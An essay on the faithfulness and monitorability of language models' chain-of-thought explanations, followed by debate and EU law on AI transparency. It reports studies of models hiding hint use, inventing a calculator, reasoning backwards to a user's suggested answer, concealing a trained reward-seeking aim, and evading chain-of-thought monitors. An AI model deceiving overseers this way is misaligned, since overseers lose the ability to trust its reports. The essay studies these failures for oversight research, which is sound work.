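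Mercier and Sperber expect people to be lazy about their own arguments and more demanding about other people's. Emmanuel Trouche, working with Johansson, Hall and Mercier, tested this in 2016 with a version of choice blindness. Participants gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then assessed arguments that supposedly came from others, one of which was really their own. More than half of those who didn't recognize it rejected it, and they did so more often when their answer had been wrong.

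If the theory is right, a group may check justifications well even when none of its members can say what caused their own opinions. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that only 9 per cent of students working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle, but 15 of 20 groups of five or six did. At that rate, only about 40 per cent of such groups would include someone who could solve it alone. In some groups, then, discussion must have produced an answer that no member would have found alone. The groups could check a proposed answer without knowing how anyone had thought of it.

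People can recognize the puzzle's correct answer once someone explains it. Many questions have no such answer, and a group whose members already agree may only collect more arguments for their shared opinion. The evidence that groups assess arguments well is also stronger than the evidence about how reasoning evolved, and a checker can use the findings about groups without accepting the evolutionary account.

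Even a group that assesses reasons well can't discover a cause that nobody has mentioned, such as race in the jury experiment.

### How far sincerity helps

A self-report is more likely to be accurate if someone asks for it immediately and the cause is one that people would expect. Even an accurate report may come from common knowledge, as it seems to have done when the women explained their judgments of intelligence. Common knowledge is good enough in ordinary cases, but it fails when something unexpected has influenced the decision, which is often the reason for asking.

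A listener can't identify those cases by judging the speaker's sincerity. The shoppers who denied that position mattered presumably meant it. Johansson and colleagues' raters found people just as confident about faces they had rejected as about faces they had chosen.

Suppose a human colleague sincerely tells the archivist that he recognizes the novelist's letters by the handwriting. She can test him with letters by known authors, some in the original and some as typed transcripts. If he identifies the authors equally well from the transcripts, he doesn't need the handwriting.

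## Whether a model's explanation reports what produced its answer

The archivist could test her colleague because she knew how to remove the handwriting and leave the rest of the letter. Researchers test language models in much the same way, by changing something in the prompt and comparing the model's behavior with its explanation. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports the factors that produced the output, whether or not those factors were good reasons. If the editor's punctuation led the model to the novelist's name, a faithful explanation would mention the punctuation.

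People often assume that a chain of thought reports what produced the model's answer, although it may not. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model.

### Planting a hint

The usual test plants a cause that the researchers know about. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the procedure:

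1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, for example with B.
2. The researchers ask again, but add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. If it doesn't, they count it as unfaithful.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to the sample questions. The features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

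In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which models used a hint but denied seeing one.

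Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, and their rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. No single figure can describe how faithful a model is, because the rate depends on the hint and the scoring method. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

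Some of the switches might have happened without the hint, just as some students would have named Tide without the word pair. In those cases, an explanation that doesn't mention the professor may be accurate.

### What a missing hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Many things influence a network at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out. In their experiments on three small models, the test classed at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. When they replaced those chains of thought with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many of the experiments, and 60 per cent changed in one. In those cases the model had been using its chain of thought, even though it hadn't mentioned the hint.

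The researchers also had the models attempt the questions repeatedly. When the hint came from a professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in nearly 90 per cent of cases, while the other two did so in less than 50 per cent. Extra attempts made little difference when the researchers had put the hint in the question's metadata or marked the answer with black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that one omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But an overseer usually reads only one explanation. If a model mentions a hint 13 per cent of the time, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of 16 explanations will mention it, but an 87 per cent chance that the one the overseer reads will not. An explanation can also include minor influences and omit the decisive one. The village and the turn of phrase might each have influenced the model slightly,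 while the punctuation determined the answer.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures whether reading a model's chain of thought helps a second model predict how the first will answer a slightly different question. This test doesn't depend on whether the model mentions anything in particular. The archivist could make a similar prediction and check it herself. If the village influenced the model's answer, the model should name the novelist less often when she deletes the village from the letter.

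### How a model adds 36 and 59

In a few cases, researchers have traced a model's computation and compared it with the model's account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute that imitates part of the network using 30 million components called features. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others.

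The model added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths.

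The model's account is a sound independent justification, because anyone who can add can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95. But it is false as a process explanation, because the researchers found no sign that the model had carried the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through a different process, as training adjusted its weights. The people who explained their choice of stockings may have similarly relied on common knowledge.

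The error could matter to someone who wants to know when the model will make mistakes, though not to someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right. A tester who believed the model's account might concentrate on sums that involve carrying. But if the model works as the researchers describe, the main danger is a rough estimate that is off by more than 5. If it estimated 101 instead of 92, for example, it would answer 105, the closest number ending in 5.

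Because these paths come from a substitute for the network, Lindsey and colleagues checked them by changing the original network. They used a scientific citation in which the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume, and the same "6 plus 9" feature helped it arrive at 1995. When they replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 and 9 does.

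Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* shows that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposes that the models add by rotating these points like the hands of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a part of one model that computes several remainders of a sum in parallel. For 6 + 8, this part computes the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

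### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three chains of thought with the computations behind them. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, it took the square root of 64, as it wrote. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing.

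In the remaining example, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 and got 4. A reader would have seen a calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer.

The researchers checked this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer, and the model's reasoning always ended at the new suggestion. When they changed the suggested answer for the square root, the model still got the right answer. An overseer could test a commercial model by changing the suggested answer in the same way, without access to its network.

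The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts cover a small part of what the model does. They also chose examples where they already had a good idea of what they would find, which made their task easier than that of an overseer who doesn't know what to look for.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

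In most hint tests, the model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing out any reasoning, so it has no need to mention the hint. Dhoot (2026) explains in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* that Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguished chains of thought that rationalize an answer from those the model needs in order to compute one. They expected the second kind to be much more informative.

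To test this, they made the hint a problem the model had to solve. In an example from Dhoot's version, A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on, and the hint gives the correct option as (D × V + X) mod 4. D is 3, V is 21 and X is 23, so the total is 86. Dividing 86 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C. Emmons and colleagues found that models rarely followed hints like this, and showed their working when they did.

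They tested only Google's Gemini models, but Dhoot got similar results with 11 models from six families. Dhoot compared how often the models gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint with how often they gave that answer when there was no hint. The first rate was 3 to 38 percentage points higher with simple hints, and at most 5 points higher with complex ones. Dhoot notes that some models may have been unable to work out the complex hints, so the smaller difference doesn't show that models are more honest about them.

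METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a larger test, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Researchers gave models clues to mathematics problems the models couldn't otherwise solve, so a model that got the right answer must have used the clue. Among 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't understand the clue without writing out its reasoning, the researchers found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

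METR counted a chain of thought as faithful in this relaxed sense even if it gave a false source for its steps. For example, given the clue "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adding 7. The dream is made up, but a reader can still see the calculation and tell that it is unrelated to the original problem.

METR also had another model read each chain of thought and decide whether the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well when the clues were easy and the chains of thought often didn't mention them. This is impressive, but if only one run in 100 had used a clue, about four in five of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get models to rely on the clues, which may have made the models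 more likely to mention them.

The protection depends on the model as well as the task. Dhoot found that most of the models had to write out their work to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. Models also often wrote out work they could have done silently, and Dhoot warns that they might stop doing this if developers trained them against monitors.

### Monitorability

METR's test measures *monitorability* rather than strict faithfulness. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor, a person or another model, can detect a particular kind of behaviour from what it sees. The invented dream is unfaithful but easy to detect. An accurate account of difficult reasoning can be faithful but hard to monitor, because the monitor may not understand it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends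 that researchers say which monitor they used when they report results.

OpenAI measures monitorability with tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types. The first changes one thing in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. The second uses problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor must predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

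The score, called g-mean², is

share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared.

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of real cases and clears 90 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores 0, because it clears none of the innocent ones.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty, which accounts for most of the difference. The difference narrowed but didn't disappear when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length.

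In some health questions, an added factor changed Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Yet Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the added factor more often than Sol's did. Young found the opposite pattern in other models. A keyword search found mentions of hints in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An overseer may therefore have to read both the chain of thought and the final answer.

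Astra also needs less written reasoning to solve problems. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Such estimates are uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives 150 minutes based on one set of short-answer tasks, but only about 19 after adding imaginary longer tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all. If the increase is real, Astra can do more of the tasks for which a chain of thought is least informative.

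OpenAI also found that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought much better than Sol does, and that it can sometimes avoid detection when testers tell it to. Monitors that could also see the model's actions generally did better. When Astra needed to write down its reasoning, OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide that reasoning inside unrelated text. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, so OpenAI decided to release it. The company also concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

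Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which a network passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design didn't cause the change in Astra's control over its chain of thought. Some outside experts are more worried about competitors, who they fear will take the design further until nobody can read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish measurements of five conditions on which monitoring depends, so that outsiders can see which one failed first.

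### Whether models can report their own internal states

The addition example shows that a model can do something without being able to describe how, but it may be able to describe how it does other things. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options such as flats or loans, giving each factor a weight that the researchers had picked at random. One model might have learned to give quiet twice as much weight as natural light. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each factor and compared the reports with the weights behind the models' choices.

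The models' reports were fairly accurate. They became more accurate after the researchers trained the models on correct reports, even about decisions that weren't part of the training. Researchers compared stockbrokers' stated and inferred weights in a similar way, but nobody had set the stockbrokers' weights in advance.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey compared models' reports with their internal activity. He added the pattern of activity for a known concept to a model's internal state, then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought and what the thought was about. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, named the concept correctly about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. It couldn't have inferred the concept from its own text, because it had to name the concept before the concept had affected anything it wrote. But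 this ability is unreliable, and reporting a planted concept is very different from explaining why it chose the novelist.

In both experiments the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it themselves. The archivist has no known answer to check the model's account of her letter against. She can only judge that account by how accurate the model's reports have been on similar questions, so its reports are another kind of track-record evidence.

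### What evidence about the process adds

An overseer can use an account of how a model reached an answer to judge how far to trust the answers she can't check, even though the account may give her no reason to believe a particular answer.

For example, the archivist could remove the editor's punctuation from the trial letters. If the model then named the right author far less often, she would have evidence that its record doesn't extend to unedited letters. She couldn't get that evidence from the village or the turn of phrase.

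Evidence from inside a network can also show that habits that look unrelated share a cause, or that habits that look alike have different causes. Lindsey and colleagues examined the model that other researchers had trained to please reward models and hide this aim. They found a feature for reward models' supposed errors that was active in all 100 conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 similar texts not formatted as conversations. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the model's chance of adding an unrequested rhyme to a poem fell from about 48 to 12 per cent.

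The same features contributed only weakly when the model recommended chocolate for soup. Training seemed to have instilled most of that habit separately from the hidden aim, so the model might still recommend too much chocolate after a developer removed the aim. Someone who read only the model's answers would find both habits equally odd.

### Rewarding explanations for how they look

A model's explanation is useful evidence about how it produced its answer only if a different process would probably have led to a different explanation. Training can destroy this connection. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. The training had rewarded the answers regardless of whether the explanations were accurate.

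Penalizing a model for disclosing bad reasons could make its explanations less informative. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a supplier's name influenced the model's choice of storage boxes, and that the model's explanation mentions the name 60 per cent of the time when it did and 2 per cent of the time when it didn't. If the archivist sees no mention of the name, the chance that it influenced the choice falls to about 9 per cent. Now suppose that developers penalize the model for mentioning suppliers until it does so only 5 per cent of the time when the name did influence the choice. The absence of a mention would then lower the chance only to about 19.5 per cent, so the archivist would learn almost nothing from it, although the explanations would look better.

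Developers can try to avoid this by not scoring chains of thought, but that may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet the model's control over its chain of thought increased during training.

Developers can also reward accurate explanations when they know what produced the answer, as Plunkett and colleagues did with the weights they had chosen. Zaman and Srivastava warn that a model rewarded for mentioning hints might learn only to mention hints. To check whether it had learned more, developers would have to test it with influences unlike any used in training.

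## Whether AI is held to a stricter standard than people

When models explain their decisions without mentioning what influenced them, they do what people did in the experiments with stockings and switched photographs. Nobody has proposed, on the basis of those experiments, to stop people from making decisions. Some philosophers therefore object that insisting on knowing how an AI system reached a decision asks more of it than people have ever asked of one another.

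### The charge

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue roughly as follows:

1. People can't report much of what produces their decisions, and they often compose their reasons afterwards.
2. Other people accept those reasons anyway, even when a lot is at stake.
3. AI systems can come with explanations that are at least as informative.
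4. How much transparency a decision needs depends on what is at stake, and not on who or what makes it.
5. So it is a double standard to demand an account of an AI system's internal workings as well.

Zerilli and colleagues criticize a House of Lords committee, among others. The committee wrote in 2018 that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, and accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but disagree with the committee about what it should contain.

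They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that we usually explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A friend who asks why wants to hear that, and would learn nothing useful from a description of her neurons. For AI, they suggest explanations such as an insurer telling a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night.

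Some evidence suggests that people apply two standards. In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people seemed to demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to BPS Research Digest, the researchers think this is because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide. This mistaken belief would explain the double standard, but there could still be better reasons for it.

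The insurer's explanation can also be tested in a way that Mary's can't, since nobody can rerun her Saturday. The insurer is making a claim about how a program responds to its inputs, so anyone who can run the program can lower the figure for night driving and see whether the rate changes.

### When the design matters

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires can omit what people most need to know. Their example is Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Its stability software relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. One could say that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, but that description would also fit software that had compared three faulty sensors. Engineers had to know the design to see that the software needed a second sensor.

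Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design can matter in explaining people's behavior too. If a neurological disorder makes a patient swear uncontrollably, the disorder explains the swearing better than a wish to insult people would. But investigators can often examine a program's design and can't yet examine a brain's in the same way. People also choose how to design programs, which makes them responsible for what the programs do. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should by default expect more transparency from algorithms than from people, though other considerations can outweigh this.

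The crash shows why design matters, but it is a poor example of opaque AI. People had written the software's rules, so engineers could read them, whereas a neural network learns rules that nobody wrote.

Their other argument is about such networks. A network that recognizes dogs might rely on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³,

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. It might be true that the network would have answered "dog" if one pixel had been blue, but that wouldn't help anyone predict its answer for the next picture. Günther and Kasirzadeh think that overseers of such networks have to fall back on explanations of the design.

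This is a good objection to step 3, but it doesn't show that the stricter demand would help. The formula is already part of the design, and it is no easier to understand than the answer. Tracing recognizable features inside the network, as researchers did for 36 + 59, fails on most prompts. If neither kind of explanation is available, an overseer has to either rely on tests of the system or not use the system.

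### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Uwe Peters (2023) thinks the charge overlooks what happens after a person gives a reason. Suppose a recruiter tells an applicant that she rejected him for lack of experience, when in fact she disliked his manner. Her colleagues will expect her to reject other inexperienced applicants, and will criticize her if she doesn't. To avoid criticism, she begins to judge applicants by their experience, so the false reason she gave for the first decision becomes her real reason for later ones. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

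Peters finds support in experiments that critics use to show how unreliable people's reasons are. When participants in a choice-blindness study chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In another study, a trick reversed people's ratings of a political statement, and many still held the reversed opinion a week later, especially those who had given reasons for it.

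Post hoc explainers such as LIME have no such effect on the models they explain. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending rates a prisoner as high-risk because of his ethnicity, which was correlated with age in the training data, and the explainer gives his age as the reason. The explanation will stay false until a programmer notices. A human official who gave age as her reason would be under some pressure to start using it. Peters also warns that people who receive a machine's reasons may trust them too much, because they assume the machine has committed itself as a person would.

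Peters's argument gives an overseer a reason to treat the two kinds of explanation differently, but it doesn't help the first applicant, who still received a false account. Commitment can also make a mistake last, as it did for the people who went on choosing a face they had originally rejected. People seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, and Peters infers from this that they mostly act in line with the reasons they give. But social pressure works only where somebody can compare a person's decisions, and each participant in the jury experiment made only one. Peters expects the effect to be strongest in fields such as medicine and law, where colleagues check one another.

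He was writing about systems in which one program explains another. A language model that states its own reason can read that reason for the rest of the conversation, and may keep to it, but it normally starts a new conversation without that reason. The archivist could address this by turning the model's stated reason for choosing a storage box into a rule, putting the rule in its instructions for every later order, and counting how often its choices fit the rule. Her instruction would then bind the model, and she would know from the count how well the instruction worked.

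### What an overseer should weigh

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people, but denies that we should therefore demand no more of it. He thinks the processes that remain hidden matter. In people, these are much alike and change slowly, and we have long experience of them, whereas AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. His extreme example is that no human official would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, while some writers fear that an AI might. He also expects AI to find new forms of discrimination that nobody is looking for. The models that screened job applicants are a mild example, because they were biased in the opposite direction from human employers.

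Shared psychology helps an overseer less than Hill suggests. Nisbett and Wilson predicted what would influence their subjects no better than the subjects did. Hill also calls people's hidden processes "safe", which is too generous given the harm people have done to one another. But a manager knows that colleagues may favour their friends or tire by the afternoon, so she has some idea of what to check. Hill adds that if there were people as new and as varied as AI systems, we shouldn't trust them with decisions either. On his view, the same standard applies to both, but AI has more to do to meet it.

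Copies of one model also make the same mistakes. Suppose a woman applies to ten lenders, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing her. If ten clerks judge her independently, the chance that all ten refuse is one in ten billion. If all the lenders use the same model, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 10 per cent. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but when the lenders share a model, one mistake can leave her with no other lender to try.

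Zerilli and colleagues reply that one person's decision can also affect millions, as when a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. They would demand more transparency in both cases because the stakes are higher. That seems right, but it means a widely used model may need closer scrutiny than a single clerk doing the same job. A court's ruling is also public, so critics can challenge it immediately, whereas the woman's ten refusals would look like ten separate judgments.

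It is also harder to hold a model to account than a person. An employer can dismiss a dishonest recruiter, and a court can question her under oath. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives and so don't need it. This was easier to believe in 2019. Since then, researchers have trained models that learned to exploit their judges' errors for reward, so a model can go astray without anything like human greed. A developer or employer can still answer for what a model does, but only if they can find out what it did.

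The last difference, which favours the model, is that an overseer can rerun it. To run her swap test on a human buyer, the archivist would have to invent 200 orders and hope that he didn't remember the first set. Researchers with access to the network can also suppress a feature and see what changes, which nobody could reasonably do to a person.

Stricter demands on AI are therefore often easier to meet. Zerilli and colleagues accept that transparency is valuable, and it is fair to ask for more of it from a decision-maker that can easily provide it. Their charge of a double standard still applies to the Lords committee, since nobody can give a full account of how a large neural network or a human brain reaches a decision, but it doesn't apply to a demand for swap tests, logs and results on known cases.

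### Asking less of AI or more of people

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, argue that an official who explains a decision has to give the institution's reasons for it, whatever her own motives were. If an AI system can write legal reasons as good as a person's, they think its lack of motives doesn't matter. They are answering critics who hold that administrative law requires the reasons an official actually considered. The *Chenery* rule partly supports those critics, because it bars an American agency from defending its order in court on a ground it never adopted.

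Slosser and Olsen's approach is sound when a reader can tell from the reasons alone whether the decision was lawful. It is much weaker when several decisions would be lawful and the worry is favouritism, since the archivist's model could write a good reason for either box. They note that people tend to fit explanations to decisions they have already made, and that this is a major reason the law requires decisions to be explained and reviewable, but it could equally be a reason to ask more of people.

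An employer could have recruiters set their criteria before they see any names, record every decision, and let auditors send in invented applications. Evidence that people confabulate supports these measures at least as well as it supports relaxing the rules for AI. However, the measures cost more than tests on a model, and people have a right to privacy, which Günther and Kasirzadeh mention as another possible ground for a double standard. That right would rule out examining a recruiter's brain, but not recording whom she hired.

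Zerilli and colleagues concede that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They ask why anyone would adopt AI systems that were no better than the people they replaced.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. When a company relies on the exception for contracts or for consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and "contest the decision", as Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, though a non-binding recital does. It relates most closely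 to justification, because whoever reviews a contested decision has to judge whether it should stand.

Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, which is a right to a process explanation. The EU's highest court explained what this right covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the assessment used and how. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central requirement, to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied".

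The word "actually" rules out a plausible reason that played no part in the assessment. But the company doesn't have to describe the internal workings in full. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

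A true account of the refusal can tell her what to contest even if it doesn't show that the refusal was fair, as when Steve was denied a loan because of his postcode.

Knowing which change would have reversed a decision also has limited value. Huang and Grote argue that this information is an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If the company told her that she needed another €200 a month, for example, she wouldn't learn that it had recorded somebody else's debt as hers. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, which is practical because models are easy to rerun. Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, worries that parents who learn what they must change to keep their child will feel forced to comply, even if the demand makes no sense to them. She wants governments to justify the whole decision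 system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions that others make using the output of a high-risk AI system, in fields such as employment and education. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking, and she must think it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that used the system must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Explaining the system's role is a process explanation, though of the organization's procedure more than of the network. The "main elements" could be either the factors that led to the decision or the grounds for it. The article doesn't require the organization to show that the decision was right.

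The start date of this right is less clear. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the listed exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the July 2026 amendments didn't change the dates of provisions they didn't address. Read literally, Article 86 therefore already applies. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. An organization could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until then.

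These laws treat machines more strictly than people. If a shop assistant had refused the €10 contract on a hunch, Article 15 would have entitled the customer to a copy of her data, but not to an explanation of how the assistant decided.
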